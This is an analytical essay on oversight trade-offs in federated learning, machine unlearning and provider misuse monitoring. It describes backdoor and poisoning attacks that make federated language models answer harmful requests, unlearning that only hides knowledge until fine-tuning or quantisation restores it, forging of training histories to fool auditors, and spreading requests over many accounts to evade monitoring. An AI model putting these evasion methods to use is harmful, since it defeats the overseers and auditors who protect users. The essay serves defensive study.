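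The protocol has low overhead. With 500 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers, each client needed 0.85 seconds of computation and the server needed 2 seconds. Dropouts add the most overhead, and when 10% of clients disappeared, the server needed 62 seconds. With about a thousand clients and a million numbers each, a client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check what clients send. The server could detect an obviously nonsensical sum and repeat the round with other clients, but it would probably not detect a client that had doubled its values. At the time, they estimated that a zero-knowledge proof for even one client would take more resources than the whole protocol.

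### Why the usual defences need individual updates

A few participants can implant hidden behaviour in a shared model, so that it passes ordinary tests but misbehaves on inputs the attacker cares about. The usual defences replace the average of participants' updates with a calculation that a few unusual updates cannot change much.

In the example with updates of 2, 3 and 40, the average is 15 and the median is 3. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, also gives 3. The Krum method picks an update close to its neighbours, so it would choose 2 or 3. Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a length limit. With a limit of 5, the 40 becomes 5 and the average falls to 3.3.

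Nobody can calculate any of these from the sum alone. The updates 2, 3 and 40 have the same sum as three updates of 15, but the medians are 3 and 15. The conflict therefore follows from the definition of secure aggregation, at least when the server has to do the checking. The participants could in theory compute the median jointly through secure multi-party computation, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes the overhead as prohibitive with a single server.

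### How large the threat is

Researchers who study such attacks often assume that the attacker controls at least 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who tampers with the data on the phones, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the phones and writes the updates directly.

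At those levels, tampered data lowered the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging by 0.1 to 2 percentage points on three datasets. Norm bounding worked about as well as far more elaborate defences. With defences in place, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of clients were compromised.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also call plain averaging highly robust. That claim is harder to accept, because attackers who controlled only 0.01% of the clients and wrote their own updates lowered its accuracy by 3.7 to 10 points. Even a phone-scale system therefore seems to need a norm bound, but secure aggregation prevents the server from applying one in the ordinary way.

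Their experiments also cover only attacks that make a model worse in general. Hidden behaviour leaves general accuracy almost unchanged, so it is harder to notice and more worrying for a safety overseer. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments on digits and photographs, one client taking part in a single round could implant a hidden error if the server had no defence.

### Fine-tuning language models

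Federated fine-tuning of a language model may involve ten organisations, so one malicious participant makes up 10% of them. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights, with ten clients, three of them malicious. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, ran similar tests on the newer Llama 3.1. Both teams sent harmful requests to their finished models and had an automatic judge rate the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers when 30% of the clients were malicious and the honest ones trained on the same collection of real chatbot conversations.

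| Training | Ye and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66% | 76% |
| Malicious clients, plain averaging | 26% | 15% |
| Best of the standard defences | 28% | 21% |
| The team's own defence | 84% | 77% |

The standard defences barely helped, even though the server could see every update. Ye and colleagues think this is because honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, so their updates look alike. The attacked model remained almost as helpful as before, so a developer who measured only helpfulness would not have noticed the attack.

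The last two defences in the table need very different access. Tao and colleagues train a simple classifier in advance on examples of honest and malicious updates, and the server uses it to score each client. The classifier detected a difference that comparing the updates with one another had missed, but it needs individual updates, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Ye and colleagues instead repair the finished model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 safe and helpful answers that another language model wrote. This needs only the aggregated model, so it is fully compatible with secure aggregation.

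But the repair teaches the model to refuse only the kinds of request that the server's operator thinks of, so it may well leave hidden behaviour that appears on other inputs. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, a 2025 paper, shows that malicious clients can also mount the opposite attack and make a federated model refuse to discuss a chosen topic. The repair could do little against this, because it only adds more examples of refusal.

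Using more compromised clients makes an attack more effective but also easier to detect. In one of the tests in *FedGraph* (2026), a hidden behaviour appeared in 13% of attempts with one compromised client and in 73% with three when the server simply averaged the updates. The paper's detection method flagged a lone attacker 30% of the time and a group of three 77% of the time.

Honest participants can do similar damage without knowing it. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes that every client follows the rules but that some have picked up tainted examples from public sources. When 2% of the examples were tainted and spread evenly over ten clients, the hidden behaviour appeared more than 70% of the time. Krum kept it close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had tainted data, but failed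 once most did. Inspecting individual updates is of little use in that case, because most of them are tainted.

*FedDetox* (2026) warns that hateful or toxic content in users' own data, which may include ordinary private messages, can weaken a model's safety training. It proposes filtering the data on the device. The usual safety filters are language models too large to run on a phone, so the filter has to be smaller. Filtering on the device protects privacy well, but the server cannot verify that the filter ran.

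The threat therefore looks modest for phones if the server can enforce a norm bound. A group of ten organisations is more exposed because each has so much influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such organisations have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. That is a reasonable answer to deliberate sabotage, but a contract won't help when a hospital doesn't know its data is tainted.

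### Proofs about hidden updates

A client can prove to the server that its update has a certain property without revealing the update. Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL, in which each client sends a cryptographic commitment to every number in its update, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within a norm bound. The bound can apply to either the largest single number or the length of the whole update. The server can add the commitments together without opening them, so it can still recover the sum of the updates and check that the clients used the masks correctly. It discards any update whose proof fails.

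The bound on an update's length has to be close to the length of honest updates, which shrink as training goes on. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. Clients that lie about the length of their updates cannot move the median far unless they are close to a majority. Revealing the lengths reduces privacy slightly, which the researchers consider acceptable.

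With such a bound, a single client could no longer implant a hidden error in one round. A client that took part in every round also failed when the error concerned a common kind of input, such as ordinary sevens in a test on handwritten digits. It still succeeded on rare inputs, but the error took 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on photographs to appear half the time.

A bound tight enough to solve this would also stop the model from learning rare cases from honest clients. Models have to memorise unusual examples to handle them correctly, and an attacker can use the same ability. Differential privacy limits memorisation, so it would probably help, but the model would perform worse on rare cases. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker on a phone network is unlikely to be picked round after round, since the attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients. In a group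 of ten hospitals, however, every hospital takes part in every round.

Norm bounds also do little against the attacks on language models if malicious updates are of normal size. Tao and colleagues' classifier might do better. It is little more than a weighted sum of the numbers in part of an update, so a client could in principle prove in zero knowledge that its update passes. But the client would need to know the weights to produce an ordinary proof of this kind, and an attacker could use them to design a malicious update that passes.

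The proofs add much more overhead than the masking. For an update of 8,192 numbers, a client took 5.5 seconds to produce the proof, the server took 0.57 seconds to verify it, and the proof added about 1 MB to an encrypted update of half a megabyte. These times grow in proportion to the size of the update. An update of two million numbers would take each client about 22 minutes to prove and the server over two minutes per client to verify. That is a small update for a language model, even when clients train only a compact add-on to it.

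Lycklama and colleagues reduce this overhead in three ways. The server can start the next round before it has verified the last one, and go back if a proof fails. When the bound applies to the length of the whole update, clients can train a much smaller set of numbers, which a fixed random projection turns into changes to all the weights, so they have less to send and prove. When the bound applies to each number separately, the server can check just a random sample, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. If 10% of the numbers break the limit, the chance that a sample of 100 misses all of them is less than 1 in 30,000. An attacker who changed only a few numbers could escape detection, but could do little damage.

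*EIFFeL*, a 2021 paper by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, makes a different compromise by having the clients verify pieces of one another's updates. This allows more demanding checks, such as whether an update points in roughly the same direction as one the server computed from public data. Malicious updates that resemble honest ones still pass. A round with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, took 2.4 seconds on a small digit-recognition model. But each client has to send a piece of its update to all the others, so the amount of communication grows quickly with the number of clients.

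*ACORN*, published by Bell, Gascón and colleagues in 2022, again uses norm bounds and mainly reduces bandwidth. The checks add only about 10% to what a client sends, and a client can process 250,000 numbers in under 80 seconds. ACORN accepts much the same updates as RoFL. More recent protocols, including *Armadillo* (2025), also focus on norm bounds, while *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients commit separately to an update's direction and its length.

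Checking is easier with more than one server. A client can split its update into random-looking pieces and send one to each server, so that no server can read the update alone. In *PINE* (2023), the servers jointly verify that the update meets the norm bound and learn nothing else about it. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* describes a two-server protocol that goes further by using an aggregation method that resists malicious clients. These methods rely on the servers not pooling their pieces, and it may be hard to find a second operator whom users have reason to trust.

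### Smaller groups and sealed servers

A less demanding option is to divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each, and let the server compare the groups' sums. One unusual update stands out much more in the sum of a group of 50 than in the sum of 1,000 clients. *SAFELearning* (2021), which tries to make hidden behaviour detectable under secure aggregation, assigns clients to groups at random.

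But the check is far weaker than inspecting individual updates. A median over 1,000 separate updates can withstand almost 500 attackers. If the server receives only the sums from 20 groups of 50, ten attackers in ten different groups can affect half of the sums. A malicious update that is only slightly unusual may also be indistinguishable from the normal variation between groups. Smaller groups make the check stronger but weaken privacy, since each person's update is combined with fewer others.

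Splitting clients into smaller groups does save computation. In Bonawitz and colleagues' measurements, each client needed 1.7 seconds of computation in a group of 1,000 and 0.85 seconds in a group of 500. With 10% dropouts, the server needed 181 seconds for one group of 1,000, while two groups of 500 would take about 124 seconds in total. The amount of data each client sends falls only slightly.

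An operator can also put the server's code in a trusted execution environment. Clients use remote attestation to confirm which code is running, then send it their encrypted updates. The code can see each update, so it can apply the median, Krum or Tao and colleagues' classifier, and release only the combined result. An update that would pass one of these checks on an ordinary server will also pass it here. If the code only adds up the updates, it protects privacy just as well but restores no oversight, so overseers need to find out which checks it contains.

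This design is the most flexible, and it avoids the computation that cryptographic proofs require because the code works on plain numbers. The computing time then depends mostly on the choice of check. Norm bounding processes each update once, whereas Krum compares every pair, which means almost 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 clients. However, anyone who breaks into the enclave can read every update. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues suggested using attested hardware only to protect the initial exchange of keys. That limits the damage from a broken enclave, but it doesn't let anyone check the updates.

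### Debugging data that nobody may view

Most problems with training data arise without an attacker. An app update may save text in the wrong format, or a camera may store its pictures upside down. Engineers normally find such faults by looking at examples, especially the ones a model gets wrong. In federated training they see only aggregate figures, such as an error rate, which can reveal a problem but not its cause.

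Augenstein, McMahan and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019). They train a second model, which generates text or images, on the same clients' data. The training is federated and differentially private, so the model learns what many people's data has in common and very little about any one person. Engineers then look at the generated examples instead of the real ones.

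The team tested this by planting bugs. In one experiment, a fault in the text processing ran words together, and the only visible symptom was a rise in unknown words. A model trained to spell out the unknown words produced run-together ones, which made the cause obvious. In another experiment, half of the devices swapped black and white in their images of handwritten characters. The team trained one image generator on the devices where the classifier did well and another on those where it did badly. Comparing the two sets of generated images revealed the fault.

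The method depends on a bug affecting many people, as both of these did. A fault on a dozen phones, or a single malicious client, would probably leave no trace in the generated examples. The engineers also have to suspect a problem first, since they must choose which clients or words to train the generator on.

The method could complement a norm bound quite well. A norm bound limits the influence of a few clients but does nothing about tainted data that has spread to most of them, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A generator might reproduce that kind of contamination because so many clients share it. At a rate of 2%, an engineer who read 1,000 generated examples might see about 20 tainted ones, but would still have to recognise them as odd.

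## Unlearning and the reliability of audits and evaluations

A developer who finds private or tainted data in a training set may want to remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Researchers call this unlearning, a term they use for two rather different tasks.

One use of unlearning is to honour a person's request for deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Many researchers think the right extends to models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. The aim is to make the model what it would have been without that person's records. The other use is to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Here the aim is that nobody can get the knowledge out of the model, whichever documents it came from.

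Controlling what a model is trained on and controlling what it produces are separate aims, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still produce images closely resembling Mickey Mouse because its training pictures included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Conversely, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out someone's phone number leaves the number in the model, and the operator may have to keep a copy so that the filter can recognise it.

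### Exact and approximate unlearning

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the dataset and retrain from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. For a large model, every deletion request would then take as much computation as the original training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that takes less computation, called SISA. The developer splits the dataset into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions. With 20 shards, a deletion request requires retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

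The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, since 20 requests that fall at random will affect about 13 of the 20 shards. A developer also has to choose this scheme before training, so it can't help with an existing model. Bogen and colleagues consider such methods too expensive for today's generative models.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model instead. One common method, gradient difference, needs a "forget" set of texts and a "retain" set that represents everything the model should still know. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give its objective as

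L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors on the two sets. Training lowers L, so the minus sign makes the error on the forget set rise. With a step size of η, each step changes the weights w as follows:

w ← w + η · ∇L_forget − η · α · ∇L_retain

The number α sets how much the method protects other knowledge. At α = 0, only the first part of the objective remains, which is plain gradient ascent. The error on the forget set can grow without limit, so the objective gives training no stopping point. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried plain gradient ascent in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the model scored zero both on the questions it was supposed to forget and on those it was supposed to remember.

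Representation methods change a model's activations. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that hazardous text produces disturbed activations in some layers, while activations for harmless text stay much the same.

### Passing the test with the knowledge intact

Developers usually check a model for dangerous knowledge by asking it questions. For biology, many use WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. But a low score can mean either that the model has lost the knowledge or that something now keeps the model from using it.

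Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell these apart, starting from a strict definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The model has lost the answer only if its weights after unlearning would be the same had the other year been correct. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer, and I is the amount one quantity reveals about another.

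The test uses facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The researchers made a model unlearn all of them, trained it again on 628 and asked about the other 157. This training could not have restored the 157 facts if they were gone, but it might have if the model had only learned to withhold such answers. The training did bring answers back. For facts learned in pretraining, at least 88% of the original accuracy was recoverable after all three unlearning methods, and making the unlearning much stronger hardly reduced this.

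Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model they had trained to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect selective concealment.

Unlearning worked better on facts that the researchers had just taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, accuracy on randomly generated birthdays stayed below 35% even with the extra training, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. A benchmark that teaches a model invented facts and then removes them may therefore greatly overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

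A model's activations can be misleading too. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested a model whose score on WMDP-Bio had fallen from 64% to 30% after RMU. An interpretability tool that reads likely answers from the activations at each layer got no more than 32% right, which suggested that the knowledge was gone. Yet the strongest of the team's other tests brought the score back to 65%, and fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous questions was enough to restore most of it. A model trained to refuse such questions recovered to 57%, so RMU gave less protection than ordinary refusal training. Another method, NPO, recovered only to 47% but did more damage to the model's general knowledge.

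*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering eight unlearning methods, 65 versions of one Llama 3 model and 11 tests. Five tests varied only the prompt, while the other six altered the model, for example by fine-tuning it or removing some of its weights. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for four of the methods, along with a rating of how well the model holds an ordinary conversation.

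| Model | Plain questions | Best prompt-based test | Best test that altered the model | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

An auditor who could only send prompts would have rated representation rerouting almost perfect. TAR was the only one of the eight methods that largely held up when the model was altered, but the model TAR produced could barely hold a conversation.

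The fine-tuning in these tests used far too little text to teach the model the subject again. Some of the tests did use biology papers, but none ran for more than 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Fine-tuning tests are also useful for models that the public can reach only through prompts. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based test. In 60, it recovered at least as much as confidential prompting methods from the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what someone might later extract with a cleverer prompt. But fine-tuning can't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model, in which case retraining on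 some facts would not bring back the others.

Knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies often compress a model through quantisation, which rounds its weights to fewer possible values. Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

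Compressing a model by rounding its weights can undo unlearning. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to avoid harming other abilities, so most of them can round to the same values as before. If the largest weight is 200, for example, rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. The compressed model is then almost the same as a compressed copy of the original. With 8 bits the steps are only about 1.6, and the unlearning mostly survived. An auditor who approves the full-precision model may therefore have approved something quite different from what customers use, even if the company has acted in good faith.

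*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods for AI agents, observes that researchers using methods that change a model's weights still treat its answers to a set of test questions as sufficient evidence of what it knows. Methods that intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights, may hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

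Developers can also remove dangerous material before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for models with 6.9 billion weights. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they found no loss of ability in other subjects.

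The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the usual test, so a model can do much better than the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. In the tests by Che and colleagues, the score of a model unlearned with representation rerouting rose from 26% back to 66%, and as much as half of that rise could in principle have come from a regained ability to guess from cues such as answer length. To rule out this shortcut, O'Brien and colleagues also had models rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives,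 and the filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version.

The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subjects when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with web search could look up the missing information. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could use this to their advantage by giving trusted biologists access to a database of the sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else.

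Filtering training data does little for people who want their data deleted, because they usually ask after training has finished. It does help evaluators, who can compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the subject. The developer can also keep the rejected documents for an auditor to inspect, which a deletion request forbids.

### Damage to other abilities

Unlearning usually affects more than its target. In experiments by Łucki and colleagues, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 58% to 57% with RMU and to 52% with NPO.

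A single test of general ability can miss damage from unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive rounding by changing the most relevant parts of the model more forcefully. With gradient difference, this raised the score on general multiple-choice questions from 22.8 to 29.2, slightly above its level before unlearning. But the score for recalling facts fell from 6.7 to zero, and truthfulness got worse.

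There is less evidence on whether unlearning weakens a model's refusals of other harmful requests. The comparisons by Łucki and Che measured what the models knew and, in Che's case, how well they conversed. Fine-tuning on harmless text can undo refusal training, and approximate unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so it might do the same. Evaluators should therefore repeat all the safety tests after unlearning, including those on unrelated subjects.

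### Why an auditor can't see that data has gone

A company that has deleted somebody's data and retrained its model may still be unable to prove it. Thudi and colleagues argue that the weights can't serve as proof, because training with or without the deleted record can produce the same weights.

Their argument starts from the fact that an ordinary training step depends only on the average gradient of the batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains two records with gradients of 2 and 4. Their average is 3, the same as for two other records with gradients of 1 and 5. A company that has to delete the record with gradient 4 could claim that it used the other pair. If it makes a similar substitution at every step that involved the record, it has a complete training history in which the record never appears and the weights are the same. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

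Large batches make suitable substitutes easy to find, because their averages vary little. If individual gradients have variance σ², the chance that the average of a batch of b examples lies at least r away from the overall mean is at most σ²/(b·r²). With σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and r = 0.1, this bound is 10%. The averages of two random batches are therefore both within 0.1 of the mean, and within 0.2 of each other, at least 81% of the time.

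One remedy is to require a log of the training process. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which data it used in between. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that the results match, within a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently. This is good evidence against someone who stole a finished model, since the thief would have to invent the whole history, but it is much weaker against the model's owner, who has the true history and needs to alter only the few steps that used the deleted record.

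Thudi and colleagues reproduced the original training steps of a small network that reads handwritten digits by picking the best of many random batches, with errors of around one part in a million. They conclude that an auditor can verify only the procedure a company followed, and that neither the weights nor a log of them is enough to show that data was unlearned.

Thudi and colleagues haven't shown that forging is practical for a large language model, and an auditor with a stricter tolerance might catch a forgery. An unusual record with a large gradient should also be harder to replace than a typical one. They suggest that an easily forged training run may reveal less about the particular data behind it, so a company would find it easiest to fake the deletion of records that had left little trace. This eases the privacy concern somewhat, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the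 company broke the law.

### What deletion takes from an investigator

Suppose a hospital's model begins to misread a certain kind of scan because of records from patients who have since had their data deleted. Investigators can no longer read those records or retrain the model with and without them. Deleting conversation logs similarly limits investigations of misuse.

The law partly causes this conflict, but its exceptions can also ease it. Article 17 exempts, for instance, some research and data that a company must keep to comply with a legal ruling. Where no exception applies, a developer could keep a keyed fingerprint of each deleted record. If someone later produced a copy of the record, investigators could confirm that it had been in the training set, but they couldn't reconstruct it from the fingerprint. A regulator would still have to decide whether the fingerprint counts as personal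 data.

Keeping the training data doesn't guarantee that auditors can trace a fault to specific examples either. Thudi and colleagues point out that if different batches could have produced the same training step, a training log alone can't establish which examples caused a fault. Differential privacy also makes tracing harder, because it limits how much any one example can affect the model.

An auditor may also want to keep the old model to compare it with the new one. The old model still contains what the person wanted removed, and comparing the two models can reveal more about them. For example, if ten patients stayed in hospital for six days on average, and the average drops to five after one patient's record is deleted, that patient stayed for 10 × 6 − 9 × 5 = 15 days. An attacker with two versions of a neural network could look for records that the old model handles much more confidently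 than the new one. Randomness in training makes this comparison less reliable but may not hide an unusual record.

Approximate unlearning can reveal which data was deleted, even to someone without the original model. Zhang and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on their models and compared its success with that of the same attack on a model retrained without the deleted news articles. A score of zero meant no difference. The original model scored −99.8, while models unlearned with gradient difference and a version of NPO scored 87 and 107. The change of sign suggests that these methods overshot, making the deleted articles look less like training data than articles the model had never seen. An attacker could use that difference to identify the deleted articles.

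Developers can reduce this leakage by handling many deletions in one retraining run. This also saves money, but people wait longer for their data to be deleted. Strong differential privacy in the original training also reduces the leakage, and some people argue that this makes deletion from the model unnecessary.

### What law and policy expect of unlearning

Bogen and colleagues think policymakers expect far too much of unlearning. Their argument rests on the difference between a model and a database. A database administrator can find a person's row and delete it, but a model developer first has to decide what counts as that person's data. If someone wants their pictures removed, the developer must decide whether to include family photographs or pictures where the person is walking past in the background. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension,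 which leaves little time to retrain a large model.

Even perfect unlearning may not protect privacy or prevent misuse. After a patient's records are removed, a model could still infer their illness from the address and age in a prompt, because it has learned from similar patients. What to remove is even harder to define for a dangerous subject such as biological weapons, because much of the same biology is needed to develop vaccines. Changing a model also can't control what people do with a harmless-looking answer.

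Courts, however, don't always demand complete removal. In 2019 the EU's highest court allowed Google to hide certain search results in its European versions without removing them worldwide, as long as it at least seriously discouraged Europeans from finding them. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect that regulators would judge output suppression by whether the effort was reasonable. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach, rather than removing it. But they worry that nobody can reliably measure this difficulty, so developers tend to overestimate it.

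The results of O'Brien and colleagues also partly answer Bogen and colleagues' warning that removing training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce similar content. Filtering out a whole subject left the models without knowledge of it, even under heavy fine-tuning. But supplying the missing facts in the prompt defeated the filtering, much as Bogen and colleagues would have predicted. Unlearning seems a reasonable way to make misuse more difficult, but a company promises too much if it tells regulators that its model *cannot* reveal something.

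### Deletion that an auditor can check

Sharded training could serve both privacy and oversight. The developer would sign and publish a fingerprint of each shard and of the model trained on it. After a deletion request, only one shard and its model should change, so an auditor would have to check only one retraining run. Sharding would also help investigators trace faults. They could switch off the models one at a time, and if the fault disappeared with one of them, they would have narrowed the cause to that model's shard, a twentieth of the data, without reading anyone's records. However, each model would learn from less data, which would probably hurt performance most on rare cases.

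Signatures alone would not prevent forging, because the company could write a new log that imitates the old one. Thudi and colleagues therefore call for restrictions on the training process. The company could, for example, commit to the remaining data before the auditor supplies the random number that fixes the order of the batches. A forged history depends on hand-picked batches, so it would not match that order. The company might still include a close imitation of the deleted record in the remaining data, so the auditor also needs to know where the data came from.

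When testing for dangerous knowledge, evaluators can fine-tune the model in addition to asking their usual questions, as Deeb and Roger recommend. They can also test the compressed version that customers will use. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or at least a way to fine-tune the model under supervision. The tests don't need personal data because they can use public or invented facts, although invented facts may make the unlearning look more effective than it is.

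In the longer term, Thudi and colleagues hope for verifiable computation, which would let a company prove which data went into a training run. A trusted execution environment could do the retraining and sign fingerprints of the code, the dataset and the finished model. The company could instead produce a zero-knowledge proof, though that would be much more expensive. Checking such evidence would probably be too expensive for the person who asked for the deletion, so they suggest that a regulator could do it. The regulator would also have to inspect the company's storage, because a proof about one training run can't rule out a copy of the old model on another disk.

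## Deleting logs and detecting misuse that spans many requests

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider doesn't store people's data, so it has nothing to delete later. It can still check each request as it arrives, but it has no record connecting one request with another.

### The monitoring pipeline

Most providers look for misuse in five stages. A live classifier, usually a small model, reads each request and answer during processing and can block them. The provider then stores both in a log. Automated review searches the log for suspicious patterns, and human reviewers read what it flags. Finally, the provider enforces its rules with measures ranging from warnings to bans (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*).

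Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) describes a live classifier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When a user asks about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can block the question, pass it to an older model and tell the user. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions and that it set the filter cautiously, so some harmless questions are blocked.

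| Stage | What it needs | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Live classifier | The current request and answer | Works as before |
| Stored log | Permission to keep the text | Gone |
| Automated review | Many requests, linked to an account | Gone, unless someone else holds the text |
| Human review | The text of flagged conversations | Mostly gone |
| Enforcement | An account and a reason to act | Works, but with less evidence |

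Chat software usually sends the whole conversation with every new message because the model needs it to reply sensibly, so a live classifier can often check more than one message. ZDR therefore mainly prevents the provider from linking separate conversations, and an attacker can start a new conversation at any time.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of request is slightly more common from malicious accounts than from innocent ones. Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the request is from a malicious account. If the ratio is 0.2, the request is e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely. After n such requests,

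odds of malice = (1 / 9,999) · e^(0.2·n)

One request leaves the probability that an account is being misused at about 0.01%, which is too low to justify a classifier blocking the request. Ten requests raise it to 0.07%, 40 to about 23% and 60 to 94%. A probability of 23% might justify having a person look at the account but hardly justifies a ban, because more than three quarters of the accounts with that record are innocent.

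The calculation assumes that requests are independent once we know whether the account is malicious, but real requests often aren't. A security tester who attacks a client's network with permission may send 40 suspicious requests in a morning, all for the same innocent reason. If 40 related requests carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the probability stays at 0.07%. A monitor that ignores this will wrongly flag many people whose jobs make them look suspicious.

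If attackers spread the 40 requests evenly over eight accounts, each account reaches only 0.03%. The provider can get back to 23% by linking the accounts, for example through a shared payment card or internet address, but that requires identifying data as well as text. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged nearly 700 exchanges, which is plenty of history to analyse even without linking them.

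Stolen accounts make it harder to link requests to the same attacker, because each account has a real customer's name and payment details. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reports that hackers increasingly buy and resell stolen logins for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Attackers can also use several companies' models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026), the people who attacked a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026 used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Neither company's log would have contained the whole operation, however long the company kept it.

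In this simple model, the provider could add each request's score to a running total for the account and delete the prompt, if the contract allows it to keep scores. But a running total misses requests that are harmful only in combination. The two questions in OpenAI's example, about a software weakness and about remote access, may each score close to zero. The provider also can't run a better classifier on deleted prompts, which matters when somebody discovers a new kind of attack.

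### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations. The rule applies on every platform that offers these "covered models", including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models, each a version of Fable or Mythos.

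Besides repeated jailbreak attempts, Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that its classifiers can recognise only across many requests. Forrester mentions another purpose, reducing false alarms. This could benefit customers, since a filter that evaluates each request on its own has to be cautious, while one that can check the history might let a legitimate security team continue its work.

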